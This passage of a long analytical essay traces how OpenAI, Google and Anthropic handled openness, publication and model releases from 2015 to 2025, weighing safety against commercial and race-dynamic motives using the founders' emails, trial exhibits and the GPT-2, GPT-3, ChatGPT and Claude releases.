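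Alexander also thought that the founders exaggerated the danger of monopoly. Microsoft once seemed likely to control computing but lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments can break up companies that grow too powerful. A company could overpower a government only if its AI improved too fast for anyone to react, and in that case publishing the research would give malicious people the same power. This is the best point in the essay, because it shows that sharing is most dangerous in the same situation that makes a monopoly most frightening. The argument is weaker for a company that gains power gradually, because a government may never see a clear moment to step in.

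*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a direct reply to Alexander, rejects the hard takeoff. It argues that intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing power, and that gaining knowledge requires interaction with the world. An early human-level system would therefore improve gradually, and its use of resources would make it hard to hide. Governments could find and stop Dr. Amoral's secret project, perhaps with AI's help. This argument relies heavily on governments wanting to look, and the reply predicts that overwhelming public opinion would ensure they do.

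More recent defenders of openness stress how many people can work on the problem. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, argues that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying it, and they can't if the frontier belongs to a few secretive laboratories. He compares safety to the error correction that improved medicine and aviation. But aviation could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people, whereas Alexander worries about an error that nobody survives to correct. Brooks (2025), in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, warns of "digital feudalism", in which people depend on services that they can't inspect or change. His targets include OpenAI, which had made the counterweight argument itself ten years earlier.

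### Bostrom's analysis of openness

Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 race model, examined the question more systematically in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, published in 2017. He distinguished several things that a developer might share. Sharing safety techniques and the organisation's goals looked good to him in both the short and the long run. Sharing source code and scientific results also looked good in the short run, because more people could use existing AI cheaply, but he worried about its effect near the end of a race.

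If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ only in computing power and data, so more of them end up near the front. Bostrom imagines a method of controlling AI that takes six months to build and test, with work starting only once the rest of the system is running. In a close race, a leader that took those six months would probably lose its place, and the more competitors there are, the more likely at least one is to go ahead without the safeguard. The same applies if safety makes an AI slower. A leader that is comfortably ahead might accept a system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, at least for a while.

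Bostrom agreed with OpenAI's founders that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but he was much less convinced that many AIs would keep one another in check. Developers who build on the same public code could all copy the same flaw. Even AIs that balanced each other perfectly might not benefit people. Competition among modern humans, he noted, did little to help the other hominid species. He didn't reach an overall verdict on openness, partly because the answer depends on whether computing power or new ideas turn out to be the bottleneck.

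The 2013 formula helps clarify the disagreement between Bostrom and the founders. A leader can maintain a safety level of D/e, its lead divided by its rival's enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, that is 0.6. If publication halves the lead, the leader's safety falls to 0.3, which is Bostrom's worry. But if sharing also prevents the winner from keeping all the benefits, losing is less bad, so enmity should fall too. If it also halves, to 0.25, the leader's safety returns to 0.6. (Neither Bostrom nor the founders made this calculation.) So openness improves safety in this model only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. That seems hard to achieve, because a published algorithm shortens a lead as soon as someone uses it, whereas enmity falls only if rivals believe that the winner will share.

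A different objection would have applied even if OpenAI had published nothing. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argues that a close competitor makes DeepMind more dangerous than it was on its own, and that shared results create further competitors who may care less about safety than either DeepMind or OpenAI. The founders could answer that they didn't trust Google with a monopoly, so a somewhat riskier race was worth it. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reports disagreement both inside and outside the AI safety community, and calls the fear of concentrated power justified.

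### Sutskever's plan to share less

Alexander's essay reached the founders within three weeks. On 2 January 2016 a correspondent, whose name is redacted in the published copy, sent it to Musk and warned him that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied the same morning and conceded most of the point. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should "start being less open" as it got closer to building AI. He said the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but "it's totally OK to not share the science". He still favored sharing everything for the time being, "for recruitment purposes".

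Musk answered "Yup".

OpenAI later published the exchange in *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024) to show that Musk had understood that the mission didn't require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for AI that matches or exceeds people at most work. Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence that he agreed to everything that followed. But in March 2016 he also approved a draft answer that Brockman had written for *Wired* magazine, which said that giving research away was best in the short term but might not be later.

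OpenAI's plan to publish less dates from its first month. In Sutskever's version, publishing would become dangerous when AI was close, regardless of which laboratory was ahead.

### Google's computers

Musk's fear of Google grew through 2016. In February he estimated that DeepMind probably had a more than 10 per cent chance of building a real general AI within two or three years, and told his co-founders that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Judging by the race models, this rule is dangerous for a developer in the lead, but OpenAI was behind, and Musk used the rule to demand urgency.

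In 2017 OpenAI's founders decided that leading in AI would take much more computing power than they had thought. Sutskever explained in June that a large computer cluster used to let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university group could compete with Google. Now, he said, labs could combine hundreds of chips to run a single experiment a hundred times larger. In July he estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics chips, the kind used to train AI. OpenAI had 600 and wanted 5,000.

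China appeared as a second rival in the emails that month. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) reproduces a message in which Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and proposed turning OpenAI into a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually into a government project. Unlike Google, which was ahead and had little need of OpenAI's results, China was behind, so OpenAI's founders now had results to protect from it.

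The founders had set up OpenAI because they didn't trust Google's leaders with advanced AI. Two years later they didn't entirely trust each other with it either, and they couldn't agree on who should run the for-profit company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with majority ownership and initial control of the board. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship". They said Musk feared that Hassabis might create one, but the structure Musk proposed would allow Musk himself to do so. In the same email they questioned why Altman cared so much about being chief executive.

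In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading conference on deep learning. Google had 83, and the strongest universities had between 20 and 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Later that day Karpathy argued that computing power probably mattered most, since anyone could copy a published algorithm almost immediately, while an algorithm without large-scale computing was harmless. He added that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete but kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

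This reverses the counterweight argument. The founders feared Google in 2015 and saw that as a reason to publish. In 2018 they still feared Google and thought it led, but Karpathy and Musk now believed that hardware decided the race, so the same fear had become a reason to stop publishing. Bostrom had recognized the general problem that open algorithms make computing power matter more.

Karpathy wasn't neutral, since he went on to recommend attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his employer. Brockman still wanted OpenAI to provide public goods to the research community and to set an example that would keep other laboratories open. But in the same email he mentioned that OpenAI didn't encourage its staff to write papers. Two years earlier it had promised to strongly encourage them to publish, though that included blog posts and code as well as papers.

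Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. On 26 December that year, he wrote that without a dramatic change in execution and resources, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI announced GPT-2 seven weeks later.

### What the trial added

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported at the opening that the trial would last four weeks and that Musk and Altman would testify. Most of the important founding emails were already public by then, from earlier court filings or because OpenAI had posted them in its own defence. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* lists further emails, photographs and corporate documents that emerged during the trial.

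Exhibit 844 supports the account above. According to The Verge, Musk told the games executive Gabe Newell in it that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's ability to compete with Google and DeepMind. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate to Newell, whereas his messages to the co-founders were also part of an argument about control. In another exhibit, from long after Musk left, Altman told him how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt. Musk apologised, but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake".

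Samuel Brunson, a law professor whom Fortune interviewed, thought the first hurdle was whether a person who gives money to a charity can sue when the charity changes. In May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). The verdict has no bearing on whether publishing freely would have been safer. The emails are the useful part of the case for that question because the founders wrote them at the time, mostly without expecting an audience, although both sides chose which ones to publicise.

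### The Charter and the promise to step aside

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in April 2018. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk replied that it sounded fine. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and planned to share more work on safety, policy and standards. Bostrom had earlier made much the same distinction between what to share and what to hold back.

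OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it also promised in the Charter to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. Brockman had given the reason in his January email to Musk, writing that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies. The details would be settled case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

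In terms of the race models, OpenAI was promising to have no enmity towards a careful leader. The leader could then be as safe as it liked, however small its lead, because OpenAI wouldn't try to overtake it. But this works only if the leader believes the promise before deciding how fast to go, and the Charter gives it little reason to. The Charter names no judge, so OpenAI itself decides whether a rival is value-aligned, careful enough, and more likely than not to succeed, and a company that has just fallen behind isn't well placed to decide that impartially.

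The promise also doesn't cover a leader that OpenAI distrusts, which is the situation that led to OpenAI's founding. For that case, the Charter contains only a commitment to stay "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". OpenAI made this commitment because it thought advocacy alone would be insufficient.

OpenAI repeated the promise when it created a for-profit arm in March 2019. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk said OpenAI was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation to avoid a race, even if investors received less or nothing. By 2026 the promise's status was less clear. Euronews (2026) reported that the new principles OpenAI issued that April no longer included the commitment to step aside. Altman had recently compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and proposed sharing the technology widely so that nobody has the ring, which is close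 to what he told Levy in 2015. The Charter, with the promise intact, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware attached conditions when they let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to a stated mission as well as to its shareholders. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), one condition requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide on safety and security. The Charter counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI helps someone else achieve it, so a director could cite this duty to justify assisting a rival. But the duty is much vaguer than a promise to stop competing.

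OpenAI has never announced that the conditions for its Charter's promise have been met. The promise came closest to being tested in November 2023, when the board fired Altman and discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI employees. The talks, which Sutskever described in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, ended quickly. The Charter's conditions hardly applied, because Anthropic wasn't ahead and the directors were mainly trying to find new leadership. Anyone who wanted to invoke the promise today for Anthropic or another rival would have to argue that the rival was careful, that it was likely to reach AGI within about two years, and that it would do so before OpenAI, which could dispute any of these claims.

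### GPT-2 and staged release

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, meaning a system that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights, and was trained on about eight million web pages. OpenAI published a paper on it but released only a version less than a tenth of the size. In the announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, OpenAI said it feared people could use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It also quoted the sentence in its Charter about publishing less.

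OpenAI then released larger versions in steps:

| Date in 2019 | Largest version available to everyone | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI withholds the full model, the training code and the data |
| May | 355 million | Selected research partners get the larger versions |
| 20 August | 774 million | OpenAI has spoken to more than five groups that have replicated GPT-2 |
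| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Outsiders have already released models of about the same size |

OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce the work. It said it wanted to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss publication norms. When it released the second version in May, it considered, among other factors, how soon others were likely to replicate and publish the model.

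Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own copy and would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, largely to support a norm of caution. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original anyway. In August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent master's graduates of Brown University, published a full-sized replication that had taken about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The software company Salesforce openly released a slightly larger model in September.

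Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Anima Anandkumar, who led machine learning research at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear and obstructing reproducible science. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it reported mixed findings. Readers in a survey by Cornell University researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for the version half its size. Extremism researchers found they could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output, a rate OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be relied on alone. But OpenAI also said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

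That result is hard to interpret. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may not have been much use to criminals, in which case releasing it at once would have done no harm. OpenAI presented the staged release partly as practice. It kept to its schedule even after similar models were public, so that the field would have a complete example to study.

OpenAI could withhold GPT-2 only while it was ahead of whoever was most willing to publish. Google could have trained a similar model at any time, but its position hardly mattered because it had no particular reason to release one. Two recent graduates with some cloud credit ended OpenAI's lead in six months. Alexander had made the same point about danger, arguing that the least cautious person with enough computers decides for everyone.

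### GPT-3 and access without weights

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper describing GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. This time OpenAI set no schedule for releasing the weights. In June it began offering access through an *API*, a service that lets customers send text to a model on the developer's computers and get its response. At first people had to apply, and OpenAI vetted how they planned to use the model.

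OpenAI gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 only through an API. Selling access would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The model was so large that few people outside big companies could have run it themselves. And OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the model through an API, which is impossible once people have the weights. The last reason is a good one for leaders and followers alike. But the commercial reason had become much stronger since 2018. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and in September 2020 it obtained an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology. Safety, revenue and protecting a lead were now all reasons for the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone which of them OpenAI cared about most.

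The timing also doesn't show whether OpenAI withheld GPT-3 to follow an earlier plan or to protect a lead. Sutskever's 2016 plan was to share less as AI got closer, and GPT-3 was a step closer. It was also the first OpenAI language model that was far larger than anything a competitor had shown, so OpenAI began to withhold its best model permanently at about the time it gained a valuable lead.

Still, OpenAI was much less secretive about its methods than its weights. The GPT-3 paper described the model's design, size and main sources of training text, and showed that performance kept improving with scale. A developer that cared only about its lead would have withheld most of this, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it declined to disclose even the size of GPT-4. Competitors used the paper. The Israeli company AI21 Labs offered a model of about the same size in August 2021, also through an API. Leahy,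 who had decided against releasing his copy of GPT-2, helped found EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3. However, the group's largest model by the end of 2021 had only 6 billion parameters.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, released a full-size open alternative to GPT-3 in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper. Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, remarked that it was odd for Facebook to be more open than a company called OpenAI. Meta still gave the largest version only to researchers who applied for it. Withholding GPT-3 had delayed an open equivalent about four times as long as withholding GPT-2 had, mostly because few groups could afford to train a copy.

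*Hyperdimensional's Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?* treats GPT-2 as the end of OpenAI's open period in language models. OpenAI did return to open weights in 2025, after Altman said it had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for GPT-3, so people in supported countries could sign up and use the model immediately. By then it had a new competitor, Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led much of the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, had left OpenAI with several colleagues at the end of 2020 to found the company.

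## ChatGPT's unexpected lead and the responses of Google and Anthropic, 2022 to 2025

In the summer of 2022, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each had language models that could hold a long, fluent conversation, but none of them had released a chatbot to the general public. Google had first shown its model, LaMDA, in May 2021. Anthropic had an early version of Claude. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August and planned to launch it in 2023. Most observers still thought Google was ahead. Its researchers had invented the transformer, the 2017 design that all three companies' models used.

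On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot built on an older model, GPT-3.5. A million people signed up in five days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* a year later that OpenAI's employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

Hao and Warzel also reported that OpenAI hurried because it had heard rumours that Anthropic was building a chatbot, which led its leaders to tell staff to launch one within weeks. The rumours were true, but Anthropic had chosen not to release its chatbot because it feared starting a race.

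### Google's caution and its alarm

Google could have released a chatbot much earlier. In January 2020 its researchers described one called Meena, but the company declined to release a public demo, citing safety and bias. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed for a public version of its successor, LaMDA. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, executives refused because the system didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, and both men left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI. By August 2022 Google was letting small groups try a restricted version of LaMDA through an app.

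This caution also suited Google's business. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release, CNBC reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had similar technology but more to lose if it gave people wrong answers. Google also earned most of its money from advertisements beside search results, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for them. Google therefore had good reason to wait even if it had never worried about harm, and it had almost nothing to lose by waiting as long as it believed that nobody else was about to launch.

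In December 2022 the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red", though Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said that he hadn't issued one himself. In January 2023 the newspaper reported on internal slides showing that Google planned to speed up its reviews and "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept in releasing AI. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

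Google had announced its own chatbot, Bard, a day earlier. An advertisement for Bard included a false claim about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March. Bloomberg then reported that employees who tested Bard had called it a "pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled her team's finding that it wasn't ready. The manager replied that she had reported the risks to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch.

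The launch itself is weak evidence that Google put commerce above safety. Once ChatGPT was available, withholding a similar chatbot protected the public much less than before, so a company concerned only with safety might have released one too. The faster reviews are stronger evidence, because competition did not make Bard's errors less harmful. James Vincent of The Verge saw the same thing across the industry. In *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, he wrote that Google and Microsoft were rushing AI into their products, "often sidelining previous ethical concerns", and noted that Microsoft had just laid off a team responsible for ethical guidelines.

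In April 2023 Google merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind, led by Demis Hassabis. DeepMind had spent years seeking more independence from Google. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had asked for a separate legal structure, partly because they thought a single corporation shouldn't control powerful AI, and that Google had refused. Pichai presented the merger as a way to build more capable systems faster and more safely. It let the two groups pool their chips and staff for one large model, Gemini, instead of competing for them. But it also made DeepMind responsible for Google's most important product, and a company thinking mainly about safety seems unlikely to have chosen that moment to do so.

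### Google publishes less

Google's researchers had published freely for years, and OpenAI had built its models on their transformer. In January 2023 Hassabis told *Time* that the field might have to start thinking about "freeloaders", who read everyone's research without contributing any. The next month, according to the *Washington Post*, Dean told Google's researchers that they could share their work only after Google had turned it into products. He said OpenAI had been keeping up with Google by reading its papers.

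In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had further restricted publication, with tougher vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher said they couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now. Current and former staff also said it had held back research that made Gemini look worse than its rivals, and a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT, which it worried OpenAI might see as retaliation. Someone close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws, and Google DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

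These rules look mostly commercial. A safety rule would sort papers by how much harm a reader could do with them, which doesn't depend on whether Google has put the method in a product. The *Financial Times* described the six-month embargo as a way to protect Google's competitive edge. An embargo could also serve safety if someone used the time to prepare defences, as software companies do when security researchers tell them about a flaw before announcing it. If the staff's account is right, the clearest evidence of a commercial motive is the treatment of unflattering results, since hiding a model's weaknesses makes its users less safe.

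Dean's rule also shows that a company can behave like a follower and a leader at once. Google took more risks with releases because it was behind in chatbots in 2023, but it tightened its publishing because it still thought it was ahead in research.

### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 with a 98-page technical document that gave no details of the model's size, hardware, training data or training methods. OpenAI attributed the omission to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The GPT-3 paper had given much more detail.

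Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company's secrecy had more to do with competition than safety. He told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous. Kahn (2023), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that he gave the same ranking, saying the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment" and OpenAI didn't want rivals to replicate GPT-4 quickly. His account is fairly believable because companies usually prefer to seem careful rather than greedy.

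Asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever told Vincent, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He said that open-sourcing extremely powerful AI was a bad idea, and that this would be obvious to everyone in a few years. OpenAI was carrying out the plan in his January 2016 email, which the public hadn't yet seen, though his answer made it sound as if he had changed his mind about openness.

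The remark still spread through the industry, as did jokes about OpenAI's name. Fortune (2023) quoted the co-founder of a German start-up who suggested asking whether OpenAI would "consider a name change". Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI told Vincent that people can't judge where a model will fail without knowing what data it was trained on, just as nobody should trust a self-driving car in snow if it was trained only in good weather. Sutskever conceded that it would be good for more people to study the models, and said that OpenAI gave some academic institutions access for that purpose.

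Some of the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4, such as how many chips trained it or how much carbon the training emitted, wouldn't help anyone misuse it but would help a competitor estimate the cost of a copy. OpenAI could answer that keeping the recipe from competitors is a safety measure because some of them will be careless. Scott Alexander made this argument earlier with his example of Dr. Amoral, but a company could use it to justify almost any trade secret. One way to test it would be to check whether OpenAI shared the same details confidentially with regulators or with rivals it considered careful.

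OpenAI may also have had a legal motive for keeping its training data secret, since artists and a picture agency were already suing the makers of image generators for training on their work. Sutskever told Vincent that OpenAI withheld the data for the same reason it withheld the model's size, because "training data is technology". He didn't reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out pirated material in the data.

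OpenAI's handling of the release date is better evidence that it took safety seriously. Its researchers told Kahn that they had spent about six months after GPT-4's main training making the model safer and easier to use. OpenAI disclosed in a document on the model's risks that it had also hired forecasters to predict how the launch would affect the race among developers. The forecasters expected that a further six months' delay and a quieter launch would slow the race. OpenAI didn't take the extra six months. It remarked that quiet launches had recently done little to prevent excitement, which was true of ChatGPT's launch.

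Releasing early had also turned out to strengthen a company's lead. Ryan Lowe, who worked on making OpenAI's models follow their makers' intentions, told Kahn that feedback from ChatGPT's users had helped refine GPT-4. A company that waited did not get that feedback or anything it might have learned from it about safety.

### Why Anthropic held Claude back

Anthropic had about 50 employees in the summer of 2022. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic*, describes them debating on the company's messaging system whether to release Claude. Some feared that a successful release would lead other laboratories to rush out their own chatbots with less testing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was worried enough about this to keep Claude private. According to NDTV, he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath in February 2026 that "probably the world gained a few months" from the decision, and that Anthropic had probably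 lost the lead in consumer AI because of it.

The main evidence that safety motivated the delay is that waiting was expensive. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner made this argument in an October 2023 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They described the delay as a *costly signal*, an action that shows sincerity because an insincere company wouldn't accept the loss, and contrasted it with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. The *New York Times* reported that Altman complained to colleagues about the paper a few weeks before the board fired him.

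In 2022, Anthropic probably expected to lose much less by delaying Claude than it now appears to have lost. OpenAI's own staff guessed that ChatGPT would get 100,000 users, so Anthropic is unlikely to have known that it was giving up one of the most successful products in history. It had also raised $580 million that April, in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, so it didn't need customers immediately. Still, releasing Claude would have brought some publicity and revenue, and safety, the reason Amodei gives, explains the delay better than any commercial reason that has come to light.

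Anthropic's decision to keep Claude private was less effective than it could have been because OpenAI didn't know about it. Amodei has compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other but both end up worse off. *Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) quotes him as wanting to escape it by changing the incentives for the whole industry. But in the repeated games that Fudenberg and Koh studied, a firm holds back only if it expects its rival to do the same, and it can form that expectation only from what it sees. Anthropic had published a paper in April 2022 on training a helpful assistant, so OpenAI could easily guess that a chatbot existed, but it had no comparable evidence that Anthropic meant to keep it private. If Hao and Warzel are right about the rumours, Claude's existence led OpenAI to release ChatGPT sooner, and the world may have lost some of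 the months that Amodei thinks it gained. Announcing the decision publicly in the summer might have worked better, although it would also have advertised what Claude could do.

### "Core Views" and the investor deck

Anthropic explained the delay in releasing Claude in *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, six days before the public launch. The company thought that some safety problems would appear only in very capable models and that some safety methods work only on large ones, so it had to build such models to study them. But it also had to avoid speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. It therefore generally didn't publish research that makes models more capable, and aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities". In 2022 it had put safety research with Claude ahead of public release, and it was now deploying the model because Claude's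 advantage over the best public models had shrunk.

This release policy depends on who leads. The reasoning is that a model far ahead of anything public gives rivals much more to chase than one level with public models. The wording suggests that Anthropic thought Claude was still slightly ahead of public models. If so, that lead lasted less than a week, because OpenAI released GPT-4 the same day Claude came out.

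Anthropic's need for money may also explain the timing of Claude's release. FTX went bankrupt nineteen days before ChatGPT appeared, and Anthropic could no longer count on its largest backer. Google invested about $300 million around the turn of the year, and having a product helps a company attract investors. FTX's collapse and ChatGPT's release came so close together that it is impossible to tell from the date of Claude's release which mattered more. If ChatGPT had appeared and FTX had survived, Anthropic might have waited longer. It might also have released Claude at once, since keeping it private could no longer prevent a race. Anthropic's internal messages from December 2022 would help settle this, especially any about a release that were written before ChatGPT's success was clear.

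In April 2023, TechCrunch obtained a pitch deck in which Anthropic sought billions of dollars from investors to build a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Anthropic wrote that such models could "begin to automate large portions of the economy", and that the companies that trained the best ones in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

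That forecast is hard to reconcile with a policy of coming second. If the lead becomes permanent in 2026, a company that always lets a rival go first will stay behind for good. Anthropic's defenders have proposed two ways to reconcile them. "Anyone" might refer to new entrants, so that Anthropic and OpenAI would stay level while everyone else dropped out. Or Anthropic might build the best model and keep it private, releasing only what matched the competition. Both are possible, but investors asked for billions would probably have expected the company to sell its best product, and a private model brings in no money to develop the next one.

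The deck doesn't prove that *Core Views* was insincere. Start-ups exaggerate to investors, and *Core Views* was also a kind of advertisement, aimed at researchers who might not want to join a company that was racing. Someone who cared about safety and believed the deck's forecast might also conclude that a careful company had to win. Safety and commercial motives would then both favor racing, so the motive can't be inferred from a decision to race. The forecast has not held up well so far. During 2025 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's company xAI each released a model that led at least one prominent ranking.

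### Claude 3 and the disputed promise

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024 and said that the largest version, Opus, outperformed its peers on most common tests and was "leading the frontier of general intelligence". The company said it wanted to be at the frontier because it hypothesized that a developer there has the best chance of steering AI towards good outcomes.

Some people in the AI safety community were shocked, because they thought Anthropic had promised not to do this. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had come away from talking to Amodei with the belief that the company was committed to not advancing the frontier in any meaningful way. The writer Gwern Branwen said that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 had left him with a similar impression. The evidence on what Anthropic promised is a mixture of public statements and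 private memories:

| What Anthropic would do | Evidence | Did Claude 3 break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Not build models "way bigger" than other organisations', but work with ones "reasonably close to state of the art" | Recorded interview with Amodei, 2022 | Not as far as anyone outside can tell, since Anthropic didn't disclose its size |
| Be "thoughtful" about demonstrating frontier capabilities | *Core Views*, March 2023 | Too vague to break |
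| Not "meaningfully advance the frontier" with a launch | Moskovitz's memory of what Amodei told him | Depends on "meaningfully" |
| Build the strongest models for research, but release only second-best ones | Branwen's memory of what Amodei told him | Yes, if Opus was the best model available |

It is unclear whether Opus was the best model. Anthropic compared it with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had obtained higher scores with a newer version, GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo did better than Opus on most of the tests for which both had scores. Opus scored much higher than the original GPT-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions, but nobody had yet published a GPT-4 Turbo score for those. In an independent test on 267 word puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0, Opus 27.3 and Google's Gemini Pro 14.2. Later that month, Opus narrowly passed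 GPT-4 Turbo in a popular ranking based on users' votes. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI and perhaps led slightly in places, but it exaggerated the advance in its marketing.

Anthropic's defenders could therefore say that it had kept even the promise Moskovitz remembered. One commenter discussing *Anthropic AI made the right call* argues that the company broke no commitment about deployment. The commenter mostly accepts, "although nobody has quotes", that senior staff had privately given people the impression that Anthropic would stay at or behind the frontier. An employee recalled that the earlier strategy was to think carefully about each release, with no rule against advancing the state of the art. Anthropic's September 2023 safety framework contained no such rule either, since it tied further development to safeguards and not to other companies' progress.

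Critics answered that the exact wording matters less than who benefited from the ambiguity. People had supported Anthropic, and some had perhaps joined it, because they believed it wouldn't race. If the company knew they believed this, it could easily have corrected them with a sentence on its website.

Amodei probably told people in 2022 that Anthropic meant to avoid pushing the public frontier. Moskovitz's and Branwen's recollections largely agree, and *Core Views* describes a decision that fits them. But the written record supports only a weak promise, and nobody can establish from memories whether he was making a commitment or describing his current plan, because listeners tend to remember a plan as a promise when it is the reason they gave their support.

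In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and advertised it as better than competitors' models, including OpenAI's newest. Whether or not Claude 3 had already broken a policy of releasing second, any such policy had clearly ended by then.

Amodei explained the change by saying that the race had already begun. In August 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic hadn't caused the acceleration of the previous winter, and that Google's reaction might have mattered ten times more than anything else. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model that matches the competition, but a weaker one for releasing a better model, because a race can always get faster and each new best model gives competitors a new target. Releasing the best model needs a further reason, such as the influence that Anthropic mentioned in its Claude 3 announcement, or the money to train the next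 model. Amazon completed a $4 billion investment in Anthropic three weeks after Claude 3 came out.

Commercial and safety motives probably both shaped Anthropic's decisions, and the commercial ones seem to have mattered more as training became more expensive between 2022 and 2024. Anthropic's continued refusal to publish its capabilities research fits either motive, because it protects the company's lead and also slows everyone else. A better test would come if Anthropic had a model well ahead of anything its rivals could soon release and had to choose between selling it at a large profit and holding it back, as it did with a model in 2022.

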